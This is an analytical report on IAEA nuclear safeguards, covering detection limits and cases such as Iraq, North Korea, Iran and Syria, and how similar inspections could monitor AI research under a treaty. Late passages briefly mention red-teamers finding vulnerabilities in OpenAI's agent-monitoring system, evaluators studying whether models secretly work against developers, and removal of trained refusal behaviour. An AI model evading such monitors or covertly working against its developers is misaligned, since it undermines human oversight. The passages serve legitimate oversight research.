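- The inspectorate could assume that it detects secret plants as reliably as thefts at declared ones, with a 90 percent chance if it uses every available measure. It would have almost no way to check this.
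- It could count past violations that it caught and missed. There are few known cases, and the count leaves out any violation that nobody has discovered.
- It could use Bayes' theorem to work out how likely a secret plant is, given the evidence. It would first need to say how likely the state was to build one. Equal treatment would require the same starting probability for every state, which the authors concede hardly reflects reality.
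- It could estimate the errors at each stage of its information work, from planning to reporting. That would show where to improve, but someone would still have to supply the numbers.

Planners can therefore calculate fairly well what they lose by cutting visits to a reactor, but they can only guess what they gain by spending the money on another analyst. An inspectorate that ranked AI staff by risk would have the same difficulty with staff it didn't know about.

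### How much the IAEA saved

The clearest figures on savings come from Canada, where inspections fell by two thirds under integrated safeguards, from a peak of 1,337 person-days in 2004 to 436 in 2011, according to the GAO. Measuring from a peak probably exaggerates the effect, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from state planning rather than random visits or better instruments. Inspections also declined in Japan and Germany. These three countries had traditionally taken up most of the agency's inspection time and money, so cuts there mattered far more than cuts in states with one small reactor.

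In 2014 the IAEA used shares of its budget to argue that planning inspections by state had improved efficiency. The last column of the table shows each group's share of the budget divided by the number of states in the group.

| States in 2014 | Number | Share of nuclear material | Share of safeguards budget | Budget share per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under integrated safeguards | 53 | 75% | About 50% | 0.9% |
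| With both agreements, but no broader conclusion | 54 | About 2% | About 8% | 0.15% |
| With only a comprehensive agreement | 55 | 2% | Over 20% | About 0.4% |

The agency spent at least 15 times as much per unit of material in states with only a comprehensive agreement as in states under integrated safeguards. Most of this difference probably has causes other than integrated safeguards. The states with only a comprehensive agreement included Iran, Syria, Brazil and Argentina, where the agency had disputes to investigate or complicated plants to inspect. Even a state with little material needs its own evaluation, negotiations and trips. Integrated safeguards was the most expensive category per state because it included countries with large nuclear industries. The table would be better evidence if it also included the shares from before 2001.

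The IAEA's external auditor found that, ten years after integrated safeguards began, the agency had not been able to identify the savings in a transparent way. A senior IAEA official told the GAO that it was difficult, if not impossible, to quantify the long-term benefits of the state-level concept. Others said that the concept might not save money overall, given zero real growth in the budget, but would let the agency move resources to where it had concerns.

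The GAO accepted that the benefits were plausible but objected that the agency had not estimated the staff, technology and other resources it would need to extend the concept. Without that estimate, member states could not judge whether more analysis justified fewer inspections. The GAO also noted that an estimate could have helped the agency ask for more money.

### The dispute of 2012–2014

By 2012 the IAEA planned to extend the state-level concept to every country with a safeguards agreement by 2014. Several governments objected, and in September 2012 the General Conference asked the agency to explain the concept to the Board.

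The GAO interviewed officials from 15 countries besides the United States, including Russia, China and Brazil, but did not name the ones who objected. Some complained that the concept had no objective criteria, so the agency could use it to discriminate between states. Others worried about the agency's use of "all available sources of information", or feared that inspectors would disrupt power plants for poorly defined reasons. One mission thought the confusion might discourage states from signing an additional protocol, because they could not tell how the agency would use the extra access.

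The GAO found that the objections had some merit because the IAEA had not clearly defined how it would implement the concept. As of April 2013, the agency had published no criteria, and its officials said they did not intend to share specific details with states. The agency had already stopped describing safeguards as "information-driven", a term that sounded like spying to some governments. IAEA officials thought that certain countries would never support the concept, however they explained it.

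Supporters had interests of their own. Japan, Germany and Canada all favoured the concept, and they had already had fewer inspections under integrated safeguards.

In the August 2013 report, the IAEA told the Board that it assessed state-specific factors objectively, did not use them to grade states, and left out political considerations. Members of the Board asked for more detail. The agency held six technical meetings between January and July 2014 and published the supplementary document that August. In it, the IAEA gave several assurances:

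- The concept created no new rights or obligations, and no new measures beyond those in each state's agreements.
- Checking nuclear material accounts in the field would remain the core of safeguards.
- Most information would still come from states themselves and from the agency's own work, and staff would check the rest carefully.
- The agency would consult each state while preparing its plan.

The agency responded to the charge of discrimination mainly by saying that it would follow the same procedure for all states with the same type of agreement. If it asks the same questions about A and B, their inspections can fairly differ because their fuel cycles differ. This is a good answer for factors that inspectors can see for themselves, such as hot cells or enrichment plants, but a weaker one for factors such as cooperation. The agency's examples of cooperation are factual, such as sending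 reports on time and helping to resolve anomalies. But a state that insists on its legal right to refuse a request might reasonably worry that the agency would count this against it.

States also can't check that the agency treats them equally. Each plan is an internal document, and the agency discusses only the relevant parts with the state concerned, so Brazil, for example, can't compare its plan with Japan's. Publishing the plans would settle many suspicions, but it would also show a would-be violator which routes the agency was watching least. Treatment was easier to compare under the old criteria, which set the same tasks for every state.

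One of the assurances limited the concept's usefulness. The IAEA promised that it aimed to improve inspections within each state, not to shift effort from one group of states to another. A year earlier, its officials had told the GAO that the main benefit was moving resources towards problems. An agency with a flat budget would presumably want to use the days it saved in Canada wherever it needed them most. The promise is compatible with what the officials told the GAO if the agency moves days only when it has a specific question about a state, but not if it moves them routinely.

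In September 2014 the Board and the General Conference took note of the supplementary document. In 2016 the GAO closed its recommendations on the state-level concept and marked them as implemented, based on information from the US State Department, which it had asked to act. On clarity, the State Department cited the technical meetings and the new document, which were real improvements. On resources, it cited a review of American support for safeguards that included an assessment of the IAEA's needs. The closure therefore does not show that the IAEA had calculated what the concept would cost or save.

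### Where the concept stood in 2025

In 2014 the agency was updating its 53 existing state-level approaches, and in June 2016 Kim and colleagues described the updates as still under way. The 2019 project led to another round of updates. By the end of 2023, the agency had written or updated approaches for 30 states with the refined method. Between July 2024 and June 2025 it wrote three new ones and updated 12, bringing the total to 45. All 45 states are among those with the broader conclusion, of which there were 75 in 2024, so about 30 states still needed a new or updated approach.

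The refined method changed the amount of field work very little. For almost all of the 45 states, the IAEA expected the average number of field activities to stay the same or fall, and in a few it had to add some. Inspectors shifted their attention between targets within a state. The agency noted that this outcome was consistent with its need to stay within its existing resources, so it is unclear whether the old plans were already about right or planners set targets they knew the agency could meet with those resources.

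The agency next intends to adapt the method to states with an additional protocol but not the broader conclusion, and to states with only a comprehensive agreement. After that, it will consider the nuclear-weapon states and the few countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have older agreements. More than a decade after the original 2014 target, the agency still has no common method for all states.

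The remaining savings are probably small. In 2014, states with both agreements but no broader conclusion took 8 percent of the safeguards budget. If their share is unchanged, giving all of them the broader conclusion would save the agency 4 percent of the budget, on the generous assumption that it halved the cost of inspecting them. That is about €6.9 million a year at the 2026 level, roughly what the safeguards programme loses to inflation in 2026 alone. The states with only a comprehensive agreement took a much larger share, but they would have to bring an additional protocol into force before the agency could apply integrated safeguards there.

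## What inspections detected and missed

The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 24 percent between 2010 and 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The number of facilities and other locations rose from 923 at the end of 2004, by the GAO's count, to more than 1,400 in 2025. Yet the IAEA carried out slightly fewer field activities in 2025 than in 2018, so each visit has to cover more. It is much harder to measure whether the agency still notices violations as reliably as before than to count its visits.

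### What the yearly conclusions count

The agency's most publicised figure is the number of states for which it draws a safeguards conclusion. This was 175 out of 190 for 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*, and 179 for 2025.

The increase occurred because the number of states with the old small quantities protocol, for which the agency draws no conclusion, fell from 15 to 11. It had little to do with inspections. Sada El-Balad lists the four states that amended their protocols in 2025: Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia.

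The 179 also seem to include Iran. The agency reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and a conclusion on declared material alone for another 95. It also drew conclusions for the five nuclear-weapon states and for India, Israel and Pakistan, whose older agreements cover only particular items. Those groups total 178, or 189 with the 11 states that have old protocols, so the one left over must be Iran. Yet the agency could draw no conclusion about the material previously declared at several Iranian facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The headline number rose in the same year that the agency lost track of more than ten significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

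Whether inspectors met their goals is a stricter measure than the yearly conclusions. Under the Safeguards Criteria, a facility could fail the timeliness goal because one visit came too late, so a staff shortage would affect goal results long before it affected those conclusions. The agency gives the detailed results to its Board in a restricted report and publishes only a summary. Even the full results would cover only declared sites, so inspectors could meet every goal at a state's power reactors while missing a secret enrichment plant.

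In 2005 the GAO found that the IAEA had no system for measuring how well it detected undeclared nuclear activities, and recommended that the State Department work with the IAEA to establish clear measures. The IAEA's former head of safeguards and a group of other experts cautioned that a determined country could still conceal a weapons programme.

### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Bytchkov and Carlson explain in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that all the IAEA's methods share the hypothesis that a state that breaks its agreement will leave signs inspectors should be able to detect. If inspectors detect none, the agency may conclude that the state is complying, but this conclusion is only as credible as the methods used to reach it.

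If two of the 190 states were each hiding a violation, an inspectorate with a 90 percent chance of detecting each one would miss both 1 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for an inspectorate with a 20 percent chance. A year without detections would then be good evidence that the inspectorate was the weaker one. But if no state is hiding anything, both inspectorates will find nothing every year, and outsiders don't know whether any state is hiding a violation.

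Deterrence makes the inspection record even harder to interpret. A state that expects inspectors to catch it may never start a weapons program, so a very good inspectorate might also find nothing for decades.

Trials can partly show what inspections miss when the material is declared. An operator could remove items from a store, with the IAEA's knowledge, and see whether inspectors noticed. Nobody can build a secret enrichment plant as a test, so the best evidence on undeclared activities comes from violations that were eventually exposed.

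### Iraq before 1991

Before the Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the research reactors and the fuel, and found nothing missing. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment, and the government was building large enrichment plants elsewhere.

The extent of Iraq's programme became clear only in 1991, after the Gulf War. The UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors far wider rights there than any safeguards agreement does, and defectors and foreign intelligence services helped them decide where to look.

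A bigger inspectorate would have made more visits to the same few agreed points. The agency could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never used that power to search for an undeclared plant. Bytchkov and Carlson describe an inspector's professional culture before 1991 as essentially knowledge of the criteria and their procedures, which were for checking whether a state's accounts were accurate. So the agency missed the programme partly because it had little authority to look for undeclared plants and partly because it did not see that as its job.

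Extra visits might have mattered for one part of the programme. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel before inspectors noticed, but the war stopped the work. Frequent, unpredictable visits are a good defence against such a plan.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first report, the country declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

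Inspectors took samples from the equipment where the work had been done, and laboratories dated them. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows when the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several separations in different years.

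A small team achieved this clear success within months. But the samples were not enough to determine how much more plutonium North Korea had made. The answer might have been at two suspected waste sites that appeared in American satellite images. The agency asked for a special inspection of them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April.

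North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had the skills and the legal right to inspect, but no way to gain access.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's additional protocol came into force in February 2004. That August, the government told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. They had produced about 0.2 grams, enriched to an average of 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. The government also acknowledged that scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s.

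No inspection plan based on significant quantities would have caught the laser work. At 10 percent enrichment, the 0.2 grams of uranium contained 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The experiments were worrying because of the skills the scientists gained, not the material they produced.

US and IAEA officials told the GAO that the agency's strengthened measures had revealed undisclosed activities in Iran, South Korea and Egypt. Those officials had reason to speak well of the reforms, and South Korea disclosed its activities on its own. Still, the protocol probably deserves some credit for that disclosure. It required the government to ask its laboratories what they had been doing, and it gave inspectors a better chance of detecting a false answer later. The Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the South Korean case to the Security Council.

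### Iran from 2002

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Natanz turned out to be a large enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors first saw it in February 2003.

Iran may not have broken the rules by building Natanz in secret. The version of the reporting rule, Code 3.1, that applied to Iran at the time required design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A modified version requires a state to report a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. Iran accepted that version in 2003, after Natanz had become public.

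Inspectors were effective once they knew where to go. They asked to take samples at a workshop in Tehran, and Iran delayed them for months while it renovated the building. The samples still contained traces of enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium it had never reported. The agency also established that Iran had experimented with separating plutonium in the 1990s.

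The agency failed to find Natanz mostly because its authority was limited. Before 2003 it had few grounds to visit a construction site that Iran had not declared. After that, Iran's delays were the main obstacle. More inspectors would have sped up the investigation of a complicated programme, but an exile group had already supplied the essential fact, that the site existed.

### Syria from 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The United States said publicly in April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor constructed with North Korean help.

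The IAEA had known nothing about the Syrian building. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Even so, their samples contained particles of processed uranium that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria refused to let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the Board reported Syria to the Security Council.

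In those years the agency never asked for a special inspection, although Syria's agreement allowed one. The argument for asking was that a formal refusal would have put Syria clearly in the wrong, and that the agency's power to request such inspections would soon lose its value if it went unused. But Syria would almost certainly have refused, and the evidence was already under a new building. The only other unwilling state to face such a demand, North Korea, had then announced that it was leaving the treaty. The agency's caution was understandable, but it left the case unresolved for years.

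### Capacity, authority, access and habit

| Case | Who exposed it | What mainly held the IAEA back | Would more inspectors have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Defectors, foreign intelligence and post-war inspectors | Authority and habit | Only against the planned theft of reactor fuel |
| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA inspectors, then American satellites | Access | No |
| South Korea, 2004 | South Korea | Authority, until the protocol | Hardly |
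| Iran, 2002 | An exile group | Authority, then access | Only in the follow-up |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel and the United States | Lack of information, then access and reluctance to demand it | Hardly |

A shortage of inspectors was not the main cause in any of the five cases, but this doesn't show that a flat budget did no harm, because the list is biased. Defectors and satellites are much better at exposing buildings than at exposing a few missing cans in a large store, which is the sort of violation an overstretched inspectorate would miss. If a state had stolen material that way and nobody had noticed, the case would not appear in the table.

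The table also counts all staff equally. In North Korea, Iran and Syria, the agency's best evidence came from the few people who could interpret tiny samples. In 2005 the GAO reported that the IAEA would not hire an expert with unique skills in this work because he was over its retirement age, so the United States hired him as a part-time consultant to the agency. Losing one such person could matter more than losing several inspectors who count fuel assemblies.

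Of the causes of missed detections, inspectors' limited legal authority has improved most since 1991. In 2005, 69 of the 189 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had an additional protocol in force. By 2025, more than twice as many did, though inspectors still depend on the state for access.

### The surge in Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67 percent in return for sanctions relief. From 16 January 2016 Iran also provisionally applied its additional protocol and let inspectors monitor workshops that made centrifuge parts, which an ordinary safeguards agreement does not cover.

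Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said inspectors were spending about 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran. That is over a fifth of the agency's worldwide total for 2017, though inspectors would have spent some of those days there even without the deal.

The IAEA (2025) put the cost of implementing the protocol and monitoring the deal at €10.4 million a year at 2025 prices, with €4.6 million (44 percent) coming from extrabudgetary contributions. Because the agency had borrowed most of the staff for this work from the rest of the safeguards department, a second surge at the same time would have had to draw on the same people.

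Iran stopped applying the protocol and the deal's other monitoring measures in February 2021, but in August 2025 the agency still had enough pledges from donors to cover the work until the end of January 2026.

Even at its most intensive, the monitoring did not by itself reveal everything Iran had failed to declare. In 2018 Israel announced that it had seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Inspectors later found uranium particles at several places Iran had never declared, and spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several locations.

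### Losing sight of known material

On the day of that decision, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the Israeli attacks began that morning and they never went. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran had stopped implementing the modified reporting rule in 2021, which reopened the loophole that had hidden Natanz. Under that rule, Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it.

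The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety. By then, it had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's most sensitive uranium, the roughly 440 kg enriched up to 60 percent. By November, it had lost what it calls continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites, so inspectors can no longer rely on their earlier measurements and will have to establish the whole inventory again.

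Access seemed to be returning in September 2025, when Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran later counted 11 inspections since the end of August. All were at undamaged sites. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

The agency still had satellite images. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its analysts saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images gave the agency a reason to ask for an inspection, but could not show what was in the vehicles. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels on 6 February 2026, and Iran refused, noting that the site had been attacked. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February.

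The position barely changed during the rest of 2026. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). In November the agency told the Board that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). Its only inspections in Iran that quarter were at the Bushehr power plant.

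Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the United States and Israel threaten further attacks. The argument has some force, because precise information on the uranium's location could also help an attacker find it. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The agency accepts that the situation is unprecedented but maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

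More inspectors would not have changed any of this. In a joint statement to the Board, the United States, Britain, France and Germany cited Grossi's repeated assurances that no technical reason prevented access and that inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

War has also cut the agency off from some material in Ukraine, although the Ukrainian government cooperates. For 2025 the agency again could not draw the broader conclusion there, but it found no indication of a proliferation concern.

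If Iran lets inspectors back, they may not be able to account for all of its uranium by counting what remains. Iran could, for example, show them 399 kg of the 60 percent enriched uranium and say that bombs destroyed the other 42 kg, which would contain about 25 kg of uranium-235, or one significant quantity. Inspectors would need many people to search the rubble for traces of the missing uranium while also taking stock at the seven damaged plants that held nuclear material.

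## Who an AI agreement would cover and how they would be monitored

The IAEA starts its work in a country from a list of nuclear material, whereas an inspectorate that monitored AI researchers would start from a list of names. The length of that list would depend on what the agreement banned.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, and want governments to halt the race to build AI much smarter than humans. Their treaty would ban training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, above 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, since better methods could otherwise make up for the missing computing power. This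 research would be harder to monitor than chips, which inspectors can count, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads and notes.

### How many people

The estimates in the draft's commentary depend on which group the treaty covers:

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to the most advanced models | Hundreds | The head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget |
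| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | Six companies' papers and announcements name 2,708 contributors; the rest is an allowance for companies that publish no list |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Staff of the main chip companies | About 1 million | Ten companies' headcounts add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of one online course; 47 million professional software developers |

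Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, gives a range from thousands to tens of millions of people and calls tens of thousands a reasonable estimate. That estimate seems to be a judgement rather than a separate count, since it falls between the numbers of company staff and conference attendees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's figure of more than 20,000 people working on artificial general intelligence, which is also in the tens of thousands.

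The lower numbers are uncertain. Baker and colleagues counted 529 contributors to Meta's Llama 3 model, while Scher and colleagues counted 559. Companies also differ in whom they credit. OpenAI's list of 287 GPT-4 contributors leaves out the Microsoft staff who ran the computers, while Google's list for Gemini has 1,254 names. The chip figure, by contrast, is too high because it includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, and Scher and colleagues think only a few thousand people in the industry are crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring chip companies instead of their individual employees, which would remove a million names from the list.

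### Why the list could grow

More people could end up on the list because much of the research needs little equipment. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, studied the new methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher, Barnett (2025) found that the developers of about half of those methods had used the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, which a university department or a small company could afford. The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so that half of the methods would have fallen under the limit. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to look for the people instead.

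Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability drops threefold each year, faster than the halving in the earlier example. At that rate, the 10,000-chip system in that example would need about 370 chips after three years and would fall below the 16-chip limit in just under six, compared with a little over nine years under yearly halving. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, equal to about two years of average progress.

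It is less clear how far cheap experiments widen the field. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, and Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important methods depends on the scale of training. Proving such a method would take a large cluster, which is easier to detect. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of computing power holds back research, and studies disagree.

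The ban itself should slow all of this down. Scher expects it to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of the earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. That would reduce the number of active researchers more than the number of people to watch, because the draft treaty provides for interviews with former researchers on restricted topics and checks on where they work now. A researcher who left the field would stay on the list, much as a closed reactor stays under safeguards while the operator dismantles it.

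An agreement that covered conference attendees instead of company staff would apply to 14 times as many people. By comparison, the number of sites under IAEA safeguards grew by about half between 2004 and 2025.

### If AI systems do the research

A list of researchers becomes less useful if AI systems take over the research. Scher thinks they will probably do a substantial share of it, and perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project today needs both skilled people and chips, but it will need only the chips once AI systems can do the work. Anyone with the software could then run many copies at once to do research.

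Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including managers, the staff who build and maintain data centres, and those who oversee the AI systems. The useful witnesses would then be executives, electricians and security guards, whom a list based on research skills would leave out. Baker and colleagues also suggest that companies train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could have that training removed, but whoever did so would be another potential informant. Scher adds that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. Inspectors would still have to know where the systems were running, so they would need to find the chips.

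### Five ways to monitor people

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, from sting operations to checks on chip factories. The five below rely most directly on the people who do the work or on what they do at work.

| Method | Who does the work | What the work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Inspectors, perhaps with an observer from the researcher's own country | People |
| Resident auditors | Inspectors based at the employer | Employers |
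| Signed attestations | Employees, who sign; inspectors collect and compare | Employers |
| Monitoring of work devices | Software, which inspectors oversee | Employers for the set-up, people for the alerts |
| Whistleblower channels | Informants and the staff who handle reports | Neither, unless employees must visit in person |

National governments would do some of the work. Under the draft treaty, each country has a domestic agency stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. As with the national accounting systems that the IAEA uses, this saves the inspectorate a lot of work but leaves it relying on the government it is checking.

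**Interviews.** American and Chinese officials would question researchers, and the home country could observe to prevent misconduct. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree beforehand on a narrow set of questions to protect commercial secrets. An inspector might ask an engineer how many chips her team used last month and compare the answer with her employer's declaration. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a site, and IAEA inspectors may question operators during visits under the additional protocol.

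Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of interviews unclear because a guilty team can agree on a story. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge interviews likely to be effective. Both judgements come from earlier literature and expert opinion, not from trials with AI staff. Scher also proposes sponsoring research into lie detection because even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, although scientists have not shown that polygraphs work for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

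**Resident auditors.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept two resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher and colleagues would place auditors from the United States and China only in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that closely resemble banned research. If an existing laboratory hires 100 people, the inspectorate can keep the same auditors there, but ten new laboratories need ten new postings. However, two auditors at a company of 3,000 will see far less of each person's work than two at a company of 50. An inspectorate could instead require organisations to keep records and hand over whatever it asks for. This is cheaper and probably easier to accept, but Scher considers the evidence weaker.

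**Signed attestations.** Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign statements that their organisation was not doing or planning any restricted research. Five employees signing every quarter would produce 20 signatures a year, whatever the organisation's size. American law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts each quarter, with criminal penalties for false statements. Scher thinks attestations would do little against a highly competent adversary, who could choose loyal signatories. They are more useful against an ordinary company, where a manager who wants to break the rules has to persuade several colleagues to risk prosecution.

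Software on employees' computers would record their activity and flag signs of banned work. Many companies already use similar tools to catch data leaks, but outside inspectors do not usually oversee them. An AI system could also read all of an organisation's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so inspectors would never see the rest. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. Monitoring another 1,000 employees would add little to software costs, but someone would have to investigate the extra false alarms.

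Employees could do banned work on personal devices, so Scher also considers secure offices where staff leave their phones and laptops outside. The monitoring software would have vulnerabilities too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. That system monitors AI agents, not staff, but a government determined to cheat would have much longer than three weeks to look for them.

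**Whistleblower channels.** Scher expects informants and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways of detecting secret projects. A reporting channel can be as simple as a confidential address, and its workload depends on how many reports arrive. He proposes rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty also offers asylum to informants and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them reporting a violation.

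An anonymous website is not enough if the employer, or the state behind it, has cameras in the office and control of the computers. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send staff to a nearby building that the inspectorate controls. All visits would last the same time, so that a long stay couldn't identify an informant. Inside, employees could read their employer's declarations on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives, and privately say whether anything was false. The cost of this otherwise cheap method would grow with the workforce. Baker and colleagues concede that sending all staff would be impractical at the largest firms, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees. They propose sending mainly the most relevant people.

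Informants are also more likely to expose a secret project if it needs more people. A project of 300 has ten times as many potential informants as a project of 30, including suppliers and builders who would never appear on a list of researchers. Growth in the industry as a whole doesn't give the inspectorate this advantage, because 30 well-vetted people can keep a secret just as well after the industry has doubled.

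A report also has to lead to an inspection. The draft treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if its Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections without the host's consent, though no country has ever used this right.

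### What the companies have put in place

No inspectorate does any of this yet. The closest equivalents are voluntary arrangements that two American AI companies began in 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for that work, and the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The IAEA won't let even a friendly government pay its inspectors through a voluntary contribution, so an inspector paid by the inspected party would be much less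 independent than the IAEA's.

The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, desks and access to internal tools comparable to its own risk staff's. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, the design of the models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share their work even with METR colleagues who have other projects at Anthropic.

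On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each group gets only the access its own assessment needs.

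Apollo can't publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If a treaty inspectorate accepted the same rule, the inspected party could keep most testimony out of the inspectorate's reports.

The two teams of six make 12 people. The other groups add more, but the total would have to be many times larger to matter against a workforce of 5,000. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the number should rise as models become more capable. His firm works in AI security, so he has some interest in more auditing, but his point about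 the volume of documents is hard to dispute. Unlike treaty inspectors, the evaluators study models and safeguards at a company that invited them, and they don't look for researchers doing banned work.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting this commitment. It is unclear whether Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had appointed anyone by the end of November. The accord states that codifying its steps in law may make sense later,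 according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### Surveillance and abuse

Scher, who proposes these methods, also warns that bad actors could use them for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning governments could do damage by applying them badly. He considers whistleblower channels the least risky. Monitoring software and secure offices are riskier because a government that installed them for a treaty could keep them for other purposes.

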